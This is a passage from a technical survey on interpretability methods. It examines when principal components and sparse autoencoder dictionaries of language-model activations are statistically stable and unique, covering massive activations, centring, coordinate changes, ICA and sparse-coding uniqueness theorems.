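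In some models, the variances of the principal components don't follow a power law at all. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, counted the principal components needed to explain fixed shares of the variance in each layer. The number declined smoothly with depth in Gemma, Llama and OLMo 2. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, it dropped so sharply that very few components explained even 95% of the variance. The drop coincided with massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates. The largest absolute value was about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B.

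One huge eigenvalue makes the Davis–Kahan bound worse for every other component, because the operator norm of the error grows with it while the other gaps stay the same. The large-sample formula hardly changes, because the squared leakage of PC$i$ into a dominant PC1 is tiny, about $\lambda_i/(N\lambda_1)$, and the leakage between the remaining components stays the same. A huge first eigenvalue can therefore make PC1 look extremely stable without making PC50 any more stable.

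### Correlated tokens and heavy tails

The figures so far assume independent Gaussian samples, and activations are neither independent nor Gaussian. Tokens from one document share a topic, a language and a style, so the thousandth token of a document adds less information than the first token of a new one. If every document contributes $m$ tokens, and the products $a_i a_j$ for two tokens of the same document have correlation $\rho$, the effective sample size is

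$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

For a million tokens from 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, a within-document correlation $\rho$ of only 0.01 reduces the effective sample size to about 91,000. The error of PC10 rises from 1° to 3.4°, and that of PC100 from 10° to about 34°. The value 0.01 is illustrative, and $\rho$ will differ between pairs of components. A test of reproducibility should therefore assign whole documents to one half of the data or the other. A random split of tokens puts pieces of the same document in both halves, which makes the components look more stable than they are.

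Jirak and Wahl extend their results to dependent sequences, including some with very long memory. Their assumption about extreme values is harder to set aside, because it requires each coordinate to have a bounded moment of order greater than four (the fourth moment is the average of the fourth power). If the order is only slightly above four, the probability that the guarantee fails decreases very slowly as $N$ grows. Activations are finite numbers, so all their moments exist, but a few enormous values can make the constants in such a theorem useless.

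If activations were Gaussian except that a random 1% of tokens had activations ten times as long as the rest, those tokens would supply about half of the total variance. The variance of each spurious covariance would be 25.5 times the Gaussian value, so a million tokens would give only as much precision as about 39,000 Gaussian ones. The error of PC10 would rise to 5°, and PC100 would no longer be identifiable. Correlation between tokens in the same document would reduce the effective sample size further.

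### Eigenvalues and clusters of components

When single components are not fixed, their eigenvalues may still be. Weyl's inequality states that no eigenvalue can move by more than the operator norm of the error:

$$|\hat\lambda_j - \lambda_j| \le \|\hat C - C\|_{\mathrm{op}} .$$

This bound does not depend on the gap between eigenvalues. When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, their principal components are easy to confuse, but confusing them barely changes the reported variance. In the $1/i$ spectrum, mistaking PC501 for PC500 changes it by only 0.2%.

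Weyl's inequality is too weak for the smallest eigenvalues, since an error of 0.0014 is larger than the thousandth eigenvalue, 0.001. For Gaussian data and reasonably separated eigenvalues, Wahl's leading term gives a variance of $2\lambda_j^2/N$, so a million samples fix an eigenvalue to about 0.14% of its size. In the mixture where 1% of activations are long, the error rises to about 0.9%, which is still accurate enough for most purposes. However, there must be many more samples than dimensions, or the sample spectrum spreads out, as it did with 10,000 points in 1,000 dimensions.

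Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, found the same difference between eigenvalues and eigenvectors in another matrix, which they fit to describe how a model's layers transform the residual stream. Their original estimate of the number of samples required depended on an eigenvalue gap and was impossibly large. They then showed that only the guarantee for eigenvectors needs the gap. Dropping it from the eigenvalue result lowered the requirement for GPT-2 small by nine orders of magnitude. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the eigenvalue error scaled as the number of samples to the power −0.506, close to the −0.5 the theory predicts.

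Researchers can also report the subspace that a group of components spans. Yu and colleagues prove their theorem for any run of consecutive components, from rank $r$ to rank $s$. The denominator then depends only on the gaps at the two ends, $\lambda_{r-1}-\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_s-\lambda_{s+1}$, not on the gaps inside the group. The theorem bounds the principal angles between the true and sample subspaces instead of a single angle. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later one is the smallest such angle among directions perpendicular to those already paired.

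Suppose the eigenvalues are 10, 5.01, 5.00, 4.99 and 1. The squared leakage of PC3 into its two neighbours is about $500{,}000/N$, so 10,000 samples are far too few to determine its direction. The total squared leakage out of the three-dimensional subspace spanned by PC2, PC3 and PC4 is only about $7/N$, so the same 10,000 samples determine that subspace to within about 1.5°. Estimating PC3 alone to the same accuracy would take about 700 million samples. The appropriate result to report is the subspace's projection matrix and its three eigenvalues. SAE runs can likewise agree on a subspace without agreeing on the directions inside it.

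Grouping helps less when the spectrum has no large gap at which to cut. *Perturbation bounds for eigenspaces under a relative gap condition* (Jirak and Wahl, 2018) gives a total squared error of order $k^2\log k/N$ for the subspace of the first $k$ components. This holds for power-law spectra with exponents above 1, while $k\log k$ stays below a constant times $\sqrt N$. The $1/i$ spectrum has an exponent of exactly 1, at the edge of that range, but in finite dimensions we can add up the leakage out of the subspace directly. With 1,000 dimensions and a million independent samples, the first 100 sample components deviate from the true subspace by about 1.5° (root mean square), compared with about 6° when each must match its own counterpart. The sample PC100 alone still tilts out of the true subspace by about 7.5°, because PC101 and PC102 are just outside it and have almost the same variance.

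## How principal components depend on tokens, centring and coordinates

A covariance matrix with distinct eigenvalues has only one set of principal components, but the matrix itself depends on which tokens the researcher includes, whether they subtract the mean, how they scale the activations and which vectors in the network they record. Two careful analyses of the same model can therefore produce different components, even though each set is unique for its own matrix.

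### The mixture of tokens

Suppose a sample contains several groups of tokens, such as English prose and computer code. If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the sample and has mean $\mu_g$ and covariance $C_g$, the covariance of the whole sample is

$$C = \sum_g p_g C_g + \sum_g p_g (\mu_g-\mu)(\mu_g-\mu)^\top .$$

The second sum comes from differences between the group means. If two groups have shares $p$ and $1-p$ and their means are a distance $\delta$ apart, it adds a variance of $p(1-p)\delta^2$ along the line joining the means.

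Suppose $\delta = 20$ and, within each group, the variance is 1 along that line and at most 50 in any direction perpendicular to it. If half of the tokens are code, the total variance along the line is 101, so the line is PC1. If 5% are code, the total variance along the line is 20, and PC1 is instead the direction with variance 50, which is also the correct result for its sample.

### Massive activations

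In many language models, a tiny group of tokens lies so far from the rest that it determines PC1. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) traced this to single coordinates with very large values. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, coordinates 1415 and 2533 reach magnitudes of about 2,600 and 1,500, while the median is about 0.2. By their definition, a massive value exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. At most four of the roughly 40,000 values in a short input qualified, all at the starting token and the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B, massive values occur only at the starting token, while in Mixtral-8x7B they also occur at words such as "and" and "of".

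These values hardly depend on the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141. When the researchers replaced the massive values with their means, the model performed as well as before. Setting the values to zero in one layer reduced the model's average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%. The researchers concluded that the values act as constant biases that the model needs but that carry almost no information about the input.

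*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains how the massive values arise in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks, mainly feed-forward ones, add them to a few tokens. The residual stream carries them forward until late blocks cancel them by adding nearly opposite values. A feed-forward block in these models multiplies two linear functions of its input, so its output can grow with the square of the input's component along a particular direction. Only a few tokens align with that direction. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single coordinate of the block's input controls whether the massive values appear.

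Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that rearranging the normalisation steps can suppress massive activations without making the model worse at predicting text. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) still found them in models that replace most of the standard attention layers, again at the first token and the first full stop. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) found that they also persist when the residual stream is split in two.

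Some invented numbers show the effect on PCA. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) puts the massive values in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama at around 3,000. Suppose one token in a thousand lies 3,000 away from the others along one direction, and the ordinary tokens have a total variance of 1,000. The displaced tokens contribute

$$0.001 \times 0.999 \times 3000^2 \approx 9000,$$

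or 90% of the new total. PC1 points almost exactly along the displacement. Without the displaced tokens, the total variance is 1,000 again, PC1 disappears and a direction close to the old PC2 takes its place.

If the displaced token is always the first in its sequence, the result also depends on the sequence length the researcher chooses. One token in a thousand corresponds to sequences of 1,000 tokens. For the same model and text, the displaced tokens account for almost 99% of the variance with sequences of 128 tokens and about 69% with sequences of 4,096 tokens.

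Leaving out the first position has a similar effect in at least one real model. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that it reduced PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The rule for which tokens to exclude therefore has to suit the model, and may also have to suit the prompt format. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that massive activations in Mistral-7B normally occur at the first full stop, but move to the start of the text if there is a beginning-of-sequence token there.

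### How many components the variance needs

Researchers often summarise a spectrum by its effective dimension, the number of components needed to reach a given share of the variance. The table gives Li and Subramani's counts for 50% and 90% of the variance in six models.

| Model | Length of activation | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 37 / 402 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 3 |
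| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 184 / 835 | 1 / 1 | 9 / 452 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 391 / 1,952 | 1 / 1 | 96 / 1,925 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 216 / 1,129 | 8 / 794 | 11 / 611 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 373 / 1,722 | 240 / 2,051 | 35 / 1,119 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4,096 | 404 / 1,772 | 310 / 2,279 | 41 / 1,550 |

The figures for Llama seem to contradict Delisle and Tan. If PC1 holds 97% of the variance in a middle layer, one component should be enough to explain 90%, not 2,051. The choice of tokens probably explains the difference. Li and Subramani recorded only nouns, verbs and adjectives, whereas Llama's massive activations occur mainly at the special token its tokenizer puts at the start of a text. The tokenizers of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 normally add no such token, so an ordinary word that begins a sentence can carry the massive activation and be included in the sample. Some of the differences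 between models in the table may therefore come from their tokenizers.

Other measurements vary with the tokens that researchers include. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) used every token of its prompts and found that 30 components held 40–90% of the variance in six models. *Fresh in memory* (2025) used only the last token, in one layer of a 16-layer model, and found less than 30% of the variance in the first ten components. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) also used only the last token and found that reaching 99% of the variance took on the order of a thousand components, a number that grew in proportion to the length of the activation vector. These studies also differ in models, texts and thresholds, so they do not isolate the effect of token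 choice, but a claim that activations are "low-dimensional" is still hard to interpret without a description of the sample.

Massive activations also undermine the usual rule of keeping enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance. Suppose the ordinary tokens in the invented example have a $1/i$ spectrum in 1,000 dimensions. Without the displaced tokens, it takes 224 components to explain 80% of the variance. With them included, one component explains at least 80% of the total but carries almost no information about the ordinary tokens.

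*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) shows that keeping only the highest-variance components can discard most of the linearly decodable information about a word's language. The study split activations into the components that hold 98% of the variance and the remainder, then trained linear classifiers on each part to identify which of ten languages a word came from. In the middle layers of the Qwen3 models, SmolLM3 and every BLOOM model except the smallest, accuracy was close to chance on the high-variance components and at least 99% on the remainder. OPT and XGLM did not show this pattern.

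### Centring

If a researcher does not subtract the mean first, PCA finds the eigenvectors of

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N x_i x_i^\top = C + \mu\mu^\top ,$$

and a long enough mean vector $\mu$ will pull the first component towards itself. This matters most for outlier dimensions, which are coordinates with large values on most tokens rather than on a few. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one to five such coordinates dominated cosine similarity in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others had a standard deviation of about 0.77. The mean of that coordinate alone adds $180^2 = 32{,}400$ to the uncentred matrix. The other 767 coordinates together have a variance of only about 450, so the first uncentred component would lie almost exactly along the outlier coordinate, even if its value never changed.

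A large mean vector may also explain a result in *"Average" Approximates "First Principal Component"?* (2021). In the last few layers of four language models, the average of a set of activations pointed in nearly the same direction as their first principal component. This held even when the tokens came from unrelated sentences, and even in models with random weights. A large mean produces this pattern if the data are not centred, so the pattern need not reflect anything the model has learned.

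Outlier dimensions still occur in newer models. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, found between 4 and 38 of them in the last layers of eight models. Setting them to zero lowered next-token accuracy from 43% to 34% in Pythia-12B but hardly changed it in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B. In most of the models, the outlier dimensions push predictions towards common words such as "the".

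Centring on the overall mean does not solve the problem of massive activations. In the invented example, the displaced tokens move that mean by only 3, so subtracting it removes 9 of the roughly 9,000 units of variance. Subtracting a separate mean from the displaced tokens works much better, because their values are almost constant. For the largest value in LLaMA2-7B, which has a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, this would cut the contribution to the variance by a factor of about 330 without discarding any tokens.

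### Scaling

Another common step is to standardise, which means dividing each centred coordinate by its standard deviation. Take

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 5 \\ 5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

PC1 of the raw data lies 2.9° from the horizontal axis. After standardising, both variances are 1, the covariance is 0.5 and PC1 lies at 45°. In the original units, that direction is $(10, 1)$, at an angle of 5.7°, so standardising has changed the component. In two dimensions, the standardised components are the two diagonals whenever the coordinates are correlated.

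Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising coordinates because it brought cosine similarities closer to human judgements of word similarity. But a coordinate may have a large variance because the model relies on it heavily, and standardising removes that difference in variance.

Researchers can instead scale each activation to length one. In the invented example, assume that the ordinary tokens scatter around zero. After scaling, each displaced token is no longer than any other, and its group supplies about 0.1% of the variance instead of 90%. There is a good reason to do this if the question is what the next layer receives. Llama-type models apply a step called RMSNorm before each block, which gives every vector the same length:

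$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}.$$

Raw activations are better for studying how values accumulate in the residual stream, because the layers add their outputs to the raw vector.

### Layers, texts and smooth sequences

When massive activations create PC1, it should be nearly the same across layers and texts, as long as the sample includes the first token. In LLaMA2-7B, the massive values stay nearly constant from layer 2 to layer 30. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that, after a certain layer, the first token's activation points in almost the same direction for every input.

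Some evidence suggests that other directions persist across layers too. *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (2022) found that axes separating languages stayed the same through the middle layers of a multilingual model. It found these axes with linear discriminant analysis, which uses language labels, so the result does not apply directly to principal components.

Smooth data can make components look meaningful when they are not. In a random walk, for example, each activation equals the previous one plus an independent random step. If the space has far more dimensions than the walk has steps, PC$k$ explains $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance, so PC1 explains 61% and PC2 15%. Plotted against time, the positions along PC1 trace half a cosine wave and those along PC2 trace a full one. Every new walk gives the same percentages and curves, but its components point in directions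 unrelated to those of earlier walks.

Neighbouring tokens have similar activations, and the residual stream of a single token is a running sum of layer outputs. Activations therefore share some properties with random walks, although they are not random walks. This makes a steep spectrum and a smooth curve in a plot of one document weak evidence of structure. A simple check is to compare the directions with those found in a second document, because the directions from unrelated random walks would not match.

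### Coordinates inside an attention head

Principal components also depend on the choice of coordinates, an ambiguity that more data cannot resolve. An attention head computes a value vector $v_s = W_V x_s$ for each token $s$, where $x_s$ is the normalised residual stream. For token $t$, it averages these vectors with attention weights $a_{ts}$ and writes $W_O\sum_s a_{ts}v_s$ to the residual stream. The weights $a_{ts}$ come from other matrices and do not depend on $W_V$ or $W_O$.

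Now take any invertible matrix $M$.

1. Replace $W_V$ with $MW_V$, so that every value vector $v_s$ becomes $Mv_s$.
2. Replace $W_O$ with $W_OM^{-1}$.
3. The head now writes $W_OM^{-1}\sum_s a_{ts}Mv_s = W_O\sum_s a_{ts}v_s$, exactly as before.
4. The covariance of the value vectors has changed from $\Sigma$ to $M\Sigma M^\top$.

The model still computes the same function, but its value vectors generally have different principal components. Suppose $\Sigma$ is diagonal with variances 4 and 1, and let $M$ halve the first coordinate and double the second. The variances become 1 and 4, so PC1 and PC2 swap. If $M$ only halves the first coordinate, both variances are 1 and the principal components are not unique. In general, if $\Sigma$ is invertible, $M = T^{1/2}\Sigma^{-1/2}$ gives the value vectors covariance $T$ for any positive definite $T$, so their principal components can lie along any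 set of orthogonal directions.

No test of the model's behaviour can favour one of these sets of components over another. A researcher can avoid the problem by analysing $W_Ov_s$, the contribution to the residual stream, because $M$ cancels there. When several heads share a value matrix, $M^{-1}$ has to go into each head's output matrix, but the argument is otherwise the same.

Feed-forward blocks allow a more limited change. In Llama-type models, each hidden unit is the product of a gate and a linear function of the input. Multiplying the linear function by 10 and dividing the unit's output weights by 10 leaves the block's output unchanged but multiplies the unit's variance by 100. A large enough factor can make almost any active unit dominate PC1.

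### Coordinates of the residual stream

The residual stream is more constrained. Any invertible change of coordinates would be harmless if the layers read the stream through linear maps alone, but RMSNorm divides by the vector's length, which most matrices change by different factors in different directions. A rotation $R$ preserves lengths, so

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Rh) = R\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h).$$

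We can therefore rotate everything that the model writes to the stream and undo the rotation in the weights that read it, without changing what the model computes. The covariance matrix becomes $RCR^\top$. Its eigenvalues are the same as before, and each component $u_i$ becomes $Ru_i$. The components rotate with the model and still describe the same variation between tokens. (Models with LayerNorm, such as GPT-2, also subtract the average of the coordinates, so the rotation has to leave the direction $(1,1,\dots,1)$ in place.)

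The rotation does affect whether a value counts as massive. In a model with 1,024 coordinates, a suitable rotation spreads a single value of 3,000 evenly over all of them, leaving about 94 in each. All of these are below the threshold of 100 that Sun, Chen and colleagues use, but PC1 and its share of the variance are unchanged.

Separately trained models don't share coordinates either. The standard BERT-base model has outlier dimensions at coordinates 308 and 381, but *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) found them at 218 and 674 in a BERT-base model from another training run. Comparing the components of two such models coordinate by coordinate would be meaningless. A researcher can instead run both models on the same tokens and correlate the tokens' positions along each component, since rotating either model's coordinates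 doesn't change these positions.

### The same problem for sparse autoencoders

An SAE trained on the residual stream also passes the rotation test. If we rotate the activations, the encoder and the decoder together, the code and the squared error stay the same. A general change of coordinates $M$ turns the squared error into

$$\|M(x-\hat x)\|^2 = (x-\hat x)^\top M^\top M\,(x-\hat x),$$

which penalises errors more in some directions than in others. Take a value vector $(2,1)$ and a TopK SAE that has one latent for each axis but may use only one of them. Keeping the first costs an error of 1 and keeping the second an error of 4, so the SAE does best to keep the first. After the change that swapped PC1 and PC2, the vector is $(1,2)$ and the SAE does best to keep the second, although the model computes the same function.

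Measures of seed stability also depend on coordinates. The directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are perpendicular, but stretching the first coordinate by a factor of three turns them into $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, which have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Two latents with perpendicular directions would then pass the threshold of 0.7.

Exact sparse codes are less sensitive to coordinates than principal components. If a dictionary $D$ reconstructs an activation exactly, so that $x = Dz$, then a linear change of coordinates $M$ gives $Mx = (MD)z$, and the same code $z$ works with the dictionary $MD$. Principal components lack this property because $M$ generally does not keep them orthogonal. In practice, though, SAEs leave part of the variance unexplained, and for value vectors the choice of coordinates can determine which part.

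## When a sparse dictionary is unique

Sparsity can determine directions that variances and covariances do not determine. If every activation were an exact combination of a few directions from a fixed list, that list would usually be unique apart from order and scale, even if it contained many more than $d$ directions. But the classical theorems require more data than anyone could collect, and the newer theorems about SAEs make assumptions that language-model activations probably don't meet.

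### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) is intermediate between PCA and sparse coding. It assumes that each centred activation is $x = As$, where $A$ is an unknown invertible matrix and the entries of $s$, called sources, are statistically independent. The columns of $A$ are the directions to recover. Unlike principal components, they don't have to be perpendicular, but there are still only $d$ of them.

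The usual procedure starts by whitening the data, multiplying each centred activation by $C^{-1/2}$ so that the variance is 1 in every direction. If we scale the sources to variance 1, then $C = AA^\top$ and $C^{-1/2}A$ is an orthogonal matrix. Whitening therefore makes the unknown directions perpendicular, and only a rotation is left to find. Covariances cannot identify this rotation, because whitened data have the same covariance matrix after any rotation.

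Higher moments can. The excess kurtosis of a variable $y$ with mean 0 and variance 1 is $\mathbb{E}y^4 - 3$, which is zero for a Gaussian. If two sources both have excess kurtosis $\kappa$, then the whitened data at an angle $\theta$ from the first source have excess kurtosis

$$\kappa(\cos^4\theta + \sin^4\theta) = \kappa\left(1 - \tfrac12\sin^2 2\theta\right).$$

At 45°, the excess kurtosis is half its value along the sources. The difference is large for sparse features. A feature that is 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest has an excess kurtosis of about 95. For Gaussian sources, the excess kurtosis $\kappa$ is zero, so the value is the same at every angle. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that the directions are unique, apart from order and scale, if at most one source is Gaussian.

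PCA and ICA therefore fail on different data. PCA determines the axes of the Gaussian data in example B, while ICA leaves the rotation undetermined. If the data instead consist of two independent sparse features with equal variance along perpendicular axes, ICA recovers those axes and PCA does not. ICA also returns equivalent directions in any linear coordinate system, because whitening cancels an invertible change of coordinates up to a rotation, so it would not have the problem that PCA has with value vectors in attention heads.

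Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, illustrate recovery with FastICA, a standard ICA algorithm. They mixed 64 known patterns, 8 at a time, and FastICA found all 64, though less precisely as they added noise. The data had 64 dimensions, as many as there were patterns, so there was no superposition.

With superposition, ICA finds too few directions to recover every feature. The data in example A are just three points, but their excess kurtosis is −1.5 in every direction, so fourth moments cannot identify any axes.

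### Spark and unique codes

Sparse coding requires each activation to equal $Dz$, where the dictionary $D$ has $n$ columns and the code $z$ has at most $k$ non-zero entries. It does not limit the number of directions to $d$ or assume independence.

Suppose first that we know the dictionary $D$. Its spark is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent. If two $k$-sparse codes $z$ and $z'$ give the same activation, then $D(z-z')=0$, and $z-z'$ has at most $2k$ non-zero entries. If the spark is above $2k$, any $2k$ columns are linearly independent, so $z=z'$ and the code is unique. In example A, any two directions are independent but all three sum to zero, so the spark is 3 and codes are unique with one active feature but not with two.

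Any $d+1$ vectors in $d$ dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most $d+1$, and almost every dictionary reaches that maximum. For example, activations in GPT-2 small have length 768, so a generic SAE dictionary with 16,384 latents has a spark of 769. If 64 latents are active, uniqueness requires a spark above 128. This dictionary would meet the requirement with up to 384 active latents.

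Learned dictionaries are not always generic, however. A single pair of latents with opposite directions lowers the spark to 2, because the two directions sum to zero. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) cites a study that found such pairs in SAEs for Gemma 2, among latents active on 10 to 50% of tokens. Checking for less obvious dependences is impractical, because deciding whether a matrix meets the spark condition is NP-hard.

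### From unique codes to a unique dictionary

SAE researchers face a harder case, in which both the dictionary and the codes are unknown. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, proved that the true dictionary is unique apart from order and scale if its spark is above $2k$ and the data include at least $k+1$ suitably varied activations for every possible set of $k$ active directions. Their theorem also assumed that any alternative dictionary meets the spark condition and has varied codes. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, removed these assumptions about the alternative. They showed that, with enough data, any dictionary of $n$ directions that reconstructs every activation exactly from $k$ of them must be the true one, whatever algorithm produced it.

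Their proof has three steps. Call a set of $k$ active directions a support.

1. Take many activations that share one support. If their values are varied enough, any $k$ of them span the same $k$-dimensional subspace.
2. A rival dictionary must also give each of these activations a support. It has only $\binom{n}{k}$ supports to choose from, so if there are more than $(k-1)\binom{n}{k}$ activations, at least $k$ of them must share a rival support. The subspace of that rival support is then the same as the original one.
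3. Once the subspaces match for every support, their intersections isolate single directions. With $k=2$, for example, the plane through directions 1 and 2 meets the plane through directions 1 and 3 only along direction 1, so the rival dictionary must contain that direction too.

The second step makes the theorem expensive. The table gives sufficient numbers of activations for a small synthetic problem and for the SAE above.

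| Result | Activations | $n=16$, $k=3$ | $n=16{,}384$, $k=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer, random codes | $(k+1)\binom{n}{k}$ | 2,240 | $2\times10^{182}$ |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, noisy data | $n(k-1)\binom{n}{k}+n$ | 17,936 | $4\times10^{186}$ |
| Hillar and Sommer, one set of codes that works for every dictionary | $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ | 940,800 | $9\times10^{362}$ |

There are about $4\times10^{180}$ possible supports, far more than even a trillion activations ($10^{12}$) could cover. Most supports therefore probably occur once or never in a real corpus, so even the first step of the proof fails.

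Garfinkle and Hillar show that the data need not contain every support. Suppose we arrange the 16,384 directions in four 64-by-64 grids and allow only whole rows and columns as supports. These 512 supports are enough because each direction is the only one that its row and column share. But the argument still requires more than $2\times10^{182}$ activations from each support, because an alternative dictionary could use any of its own supports.

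These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. Garfinkle and Hillar call the necessary number an open problem. A practical amount of data is enough if $k$ is small and fixed, or if the rival dictionary's codes use only a modest number of supports. With $k=1$, one activation per direction is enough. The theorems give no guarantee for an SAE's dictionary at any realistic sample size, but this doesn't show that the dictionary is non-unique.

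The same paper also bounds how many true directions a dictionary can miss when it is too large. In the grid arrangement, each extra latent can make the dictionary miss at most one true direction, as long as the dictionary is less than twice the correct size. A dictionary of 20,000 latents would therefore contain at least 12,768 of the 16,384 true directions. If the supports are instead blocks of 64 neighbours around a circle, each extra latent can make the dictionary miss 63, so at a size of about 16,644 it is no longer guaranteed to contain any true directions.

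### Coherence and restricted isometry

Spark detects only exact linear dependence. Two unit vectors 1° apart are linearly independent, so a code that uses one of them is unique, but an error of less than 1% of the activation's length is enough to confuse them. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) point out in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* that finding sparse representations is generally unstable under noise. They obtain stability by combining enough sparsity with a favourable dictionary.

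One measure of a favourable dictionary is its mutual coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two of its directions. It gives a lower bound on the spark. Suppose $s$ unit directions are dependent, so that $\sum_i c_i d_i = 0$, and let $c_1$ be the largest coefficient in absolute value. Taking the inner product with $d_1$ gives

$$|c_1| = \Big|\sum_{i>1} c_i\, d_1^\top d_i\Big| \le (s-1)\,\mu\,|c_1| ,$$

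so $s \ge 1 + 1/\mu$. Codes are therefore unique whenever $2k < 1 + 1/\mu$.

With more directions than dimensions, the coherence cannot be zero. The $n \times n$ matrix of inner products between the directions has trace $n$ and at most $d$ non-zero eigenvalues, so the sum of its squared entries is at least $n^2/d$. The diagonal supplies $n$ of this, and the other $n(n-1)$ entries have to supply the rest. This gives the Welch bound:

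$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}} .$$

For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, the lower bound on coherence is 0.035, so the coherence guarantee can cover at most 14 active latents. A random dictionary has higher coherence because the closest of its 134 million pairs has a cosine similarity of about 0.21, so the guarantee covers only two active latents. A single pair with a similarity of 0.4 reduces this to one.

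The spark bound thus allows 384 active latents, while the coherence bound allows 14 at best. Much of the gap arises because the coherence bound covers a worst case in which all overlaps are as large as the largest one and all add up. An SAE with 64 active latents may well have unique codes, but the coherence bound is too weak to prove it. The rest of the gap arises because codes can be unique and still be too sensitive to noise to recover reliably.

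The restricted isometry property measures this fragility directly. A dictionary has the property with constant $\delta$ if

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

for every $z$ with at most $2k$ non-zero entries. If two $k$-sparse codes both reconstruct an activation to within $\eta$, they differ by at most $2\eta/\sqrt{1-\delta}$. So a $\delta$ below 1 gives uniqueness, and a small $\delta$ also gives stability.

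For a random set of 128 directions in 768 dimensions, the ratio $\|Dz\|^2/\|z\|^2$ ranges from about 0.35 to 1.98. Most pairs of codes are therefore well separated, but the property must hold for the worst set too. Hillar and Sommer quote the standard rule that sparse codes are recoverable when $d \ge Ck\log(k^{-1}n)$ for some constant $C$. Here $k\log(n/k)$ is 355, so 768 dimensions are enough only if $C$ is at most about 2.2. The example SAE is near the limit of what compressed sensing can guarantee, even for a known random dictionary.

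### Recovery theorems for sparse autoencoders

The classical theorems don't cover an SAE's encoder or its training. More recent work does, but it requires stronger assumptions about the features.

The recovery theorem by Cui and colleagues relies on extreme sparsity so that tokens with exactly one active feature dominate the loss. The true dictionary reconstructs these tokens perfectly. The active feature's latent takes the full value, and ReLU sets all the others to zero because no two feature directions have a positive inner product. The theorem also assumes that the features are independent.

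The paper's uniqueness claim needs a qualification. The paper works through the proof for two perpendicular features in two dimensions and then asserts the general case, but example A has another solution. Its three latents have weights $-\sqrt2 g_1$, $-\sqrt2 g_2$ and $-\sqrt2 g_3$, shared by the encoder and decoder. For the input $g_1$, the second and third latents each take the value $\sqrt2/2$, and the output is $-g_2-g_3 = g_1$. The loss on tokens with one active feature is zero, as it is for the true dictionary. Requiring each direction to have length one rules out this solution. The rare tokens with two active features may also rule it out, because its squared error for the input $g_1+g_2$ is 1, compared with 0.25 for the true dictionary.

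The sparsity condition is unrealistic for a language model. If 64 of 16,384 features were active on average and independent, the probability that at most one was active would be about $10^{-26}$. The condition on inner products cannot hold for that many features either, because at most $2d$ directions in $d$ dimensions can avoid positive inner products with one another, which allows only 1,536 features in 768 dimensions. Cui and colleagues note that TopK and thresholded activation functions can tolerate some positive overlap, which relaxes the condition on inner products but not the one on sparsity.

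*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* allows several active features and doesn't require their number to be known in advance. Its conditions are asymptotic:

- The number of active features per token stays bounded as $n$ grows, and their values are non-negative.
- Each feature has a substantial average value when it is active.
- For any two features, the share of the first one's tokens on which the second is also active is far below $1/\sqrt n$.
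- The cosine similarity between any two feature directions tends to zero.

Under these conditions, the directions are identifiable up to a small error and splitting. Splitting means that another valid dictionary may replace one direction with several whose weighted sum recovers it.

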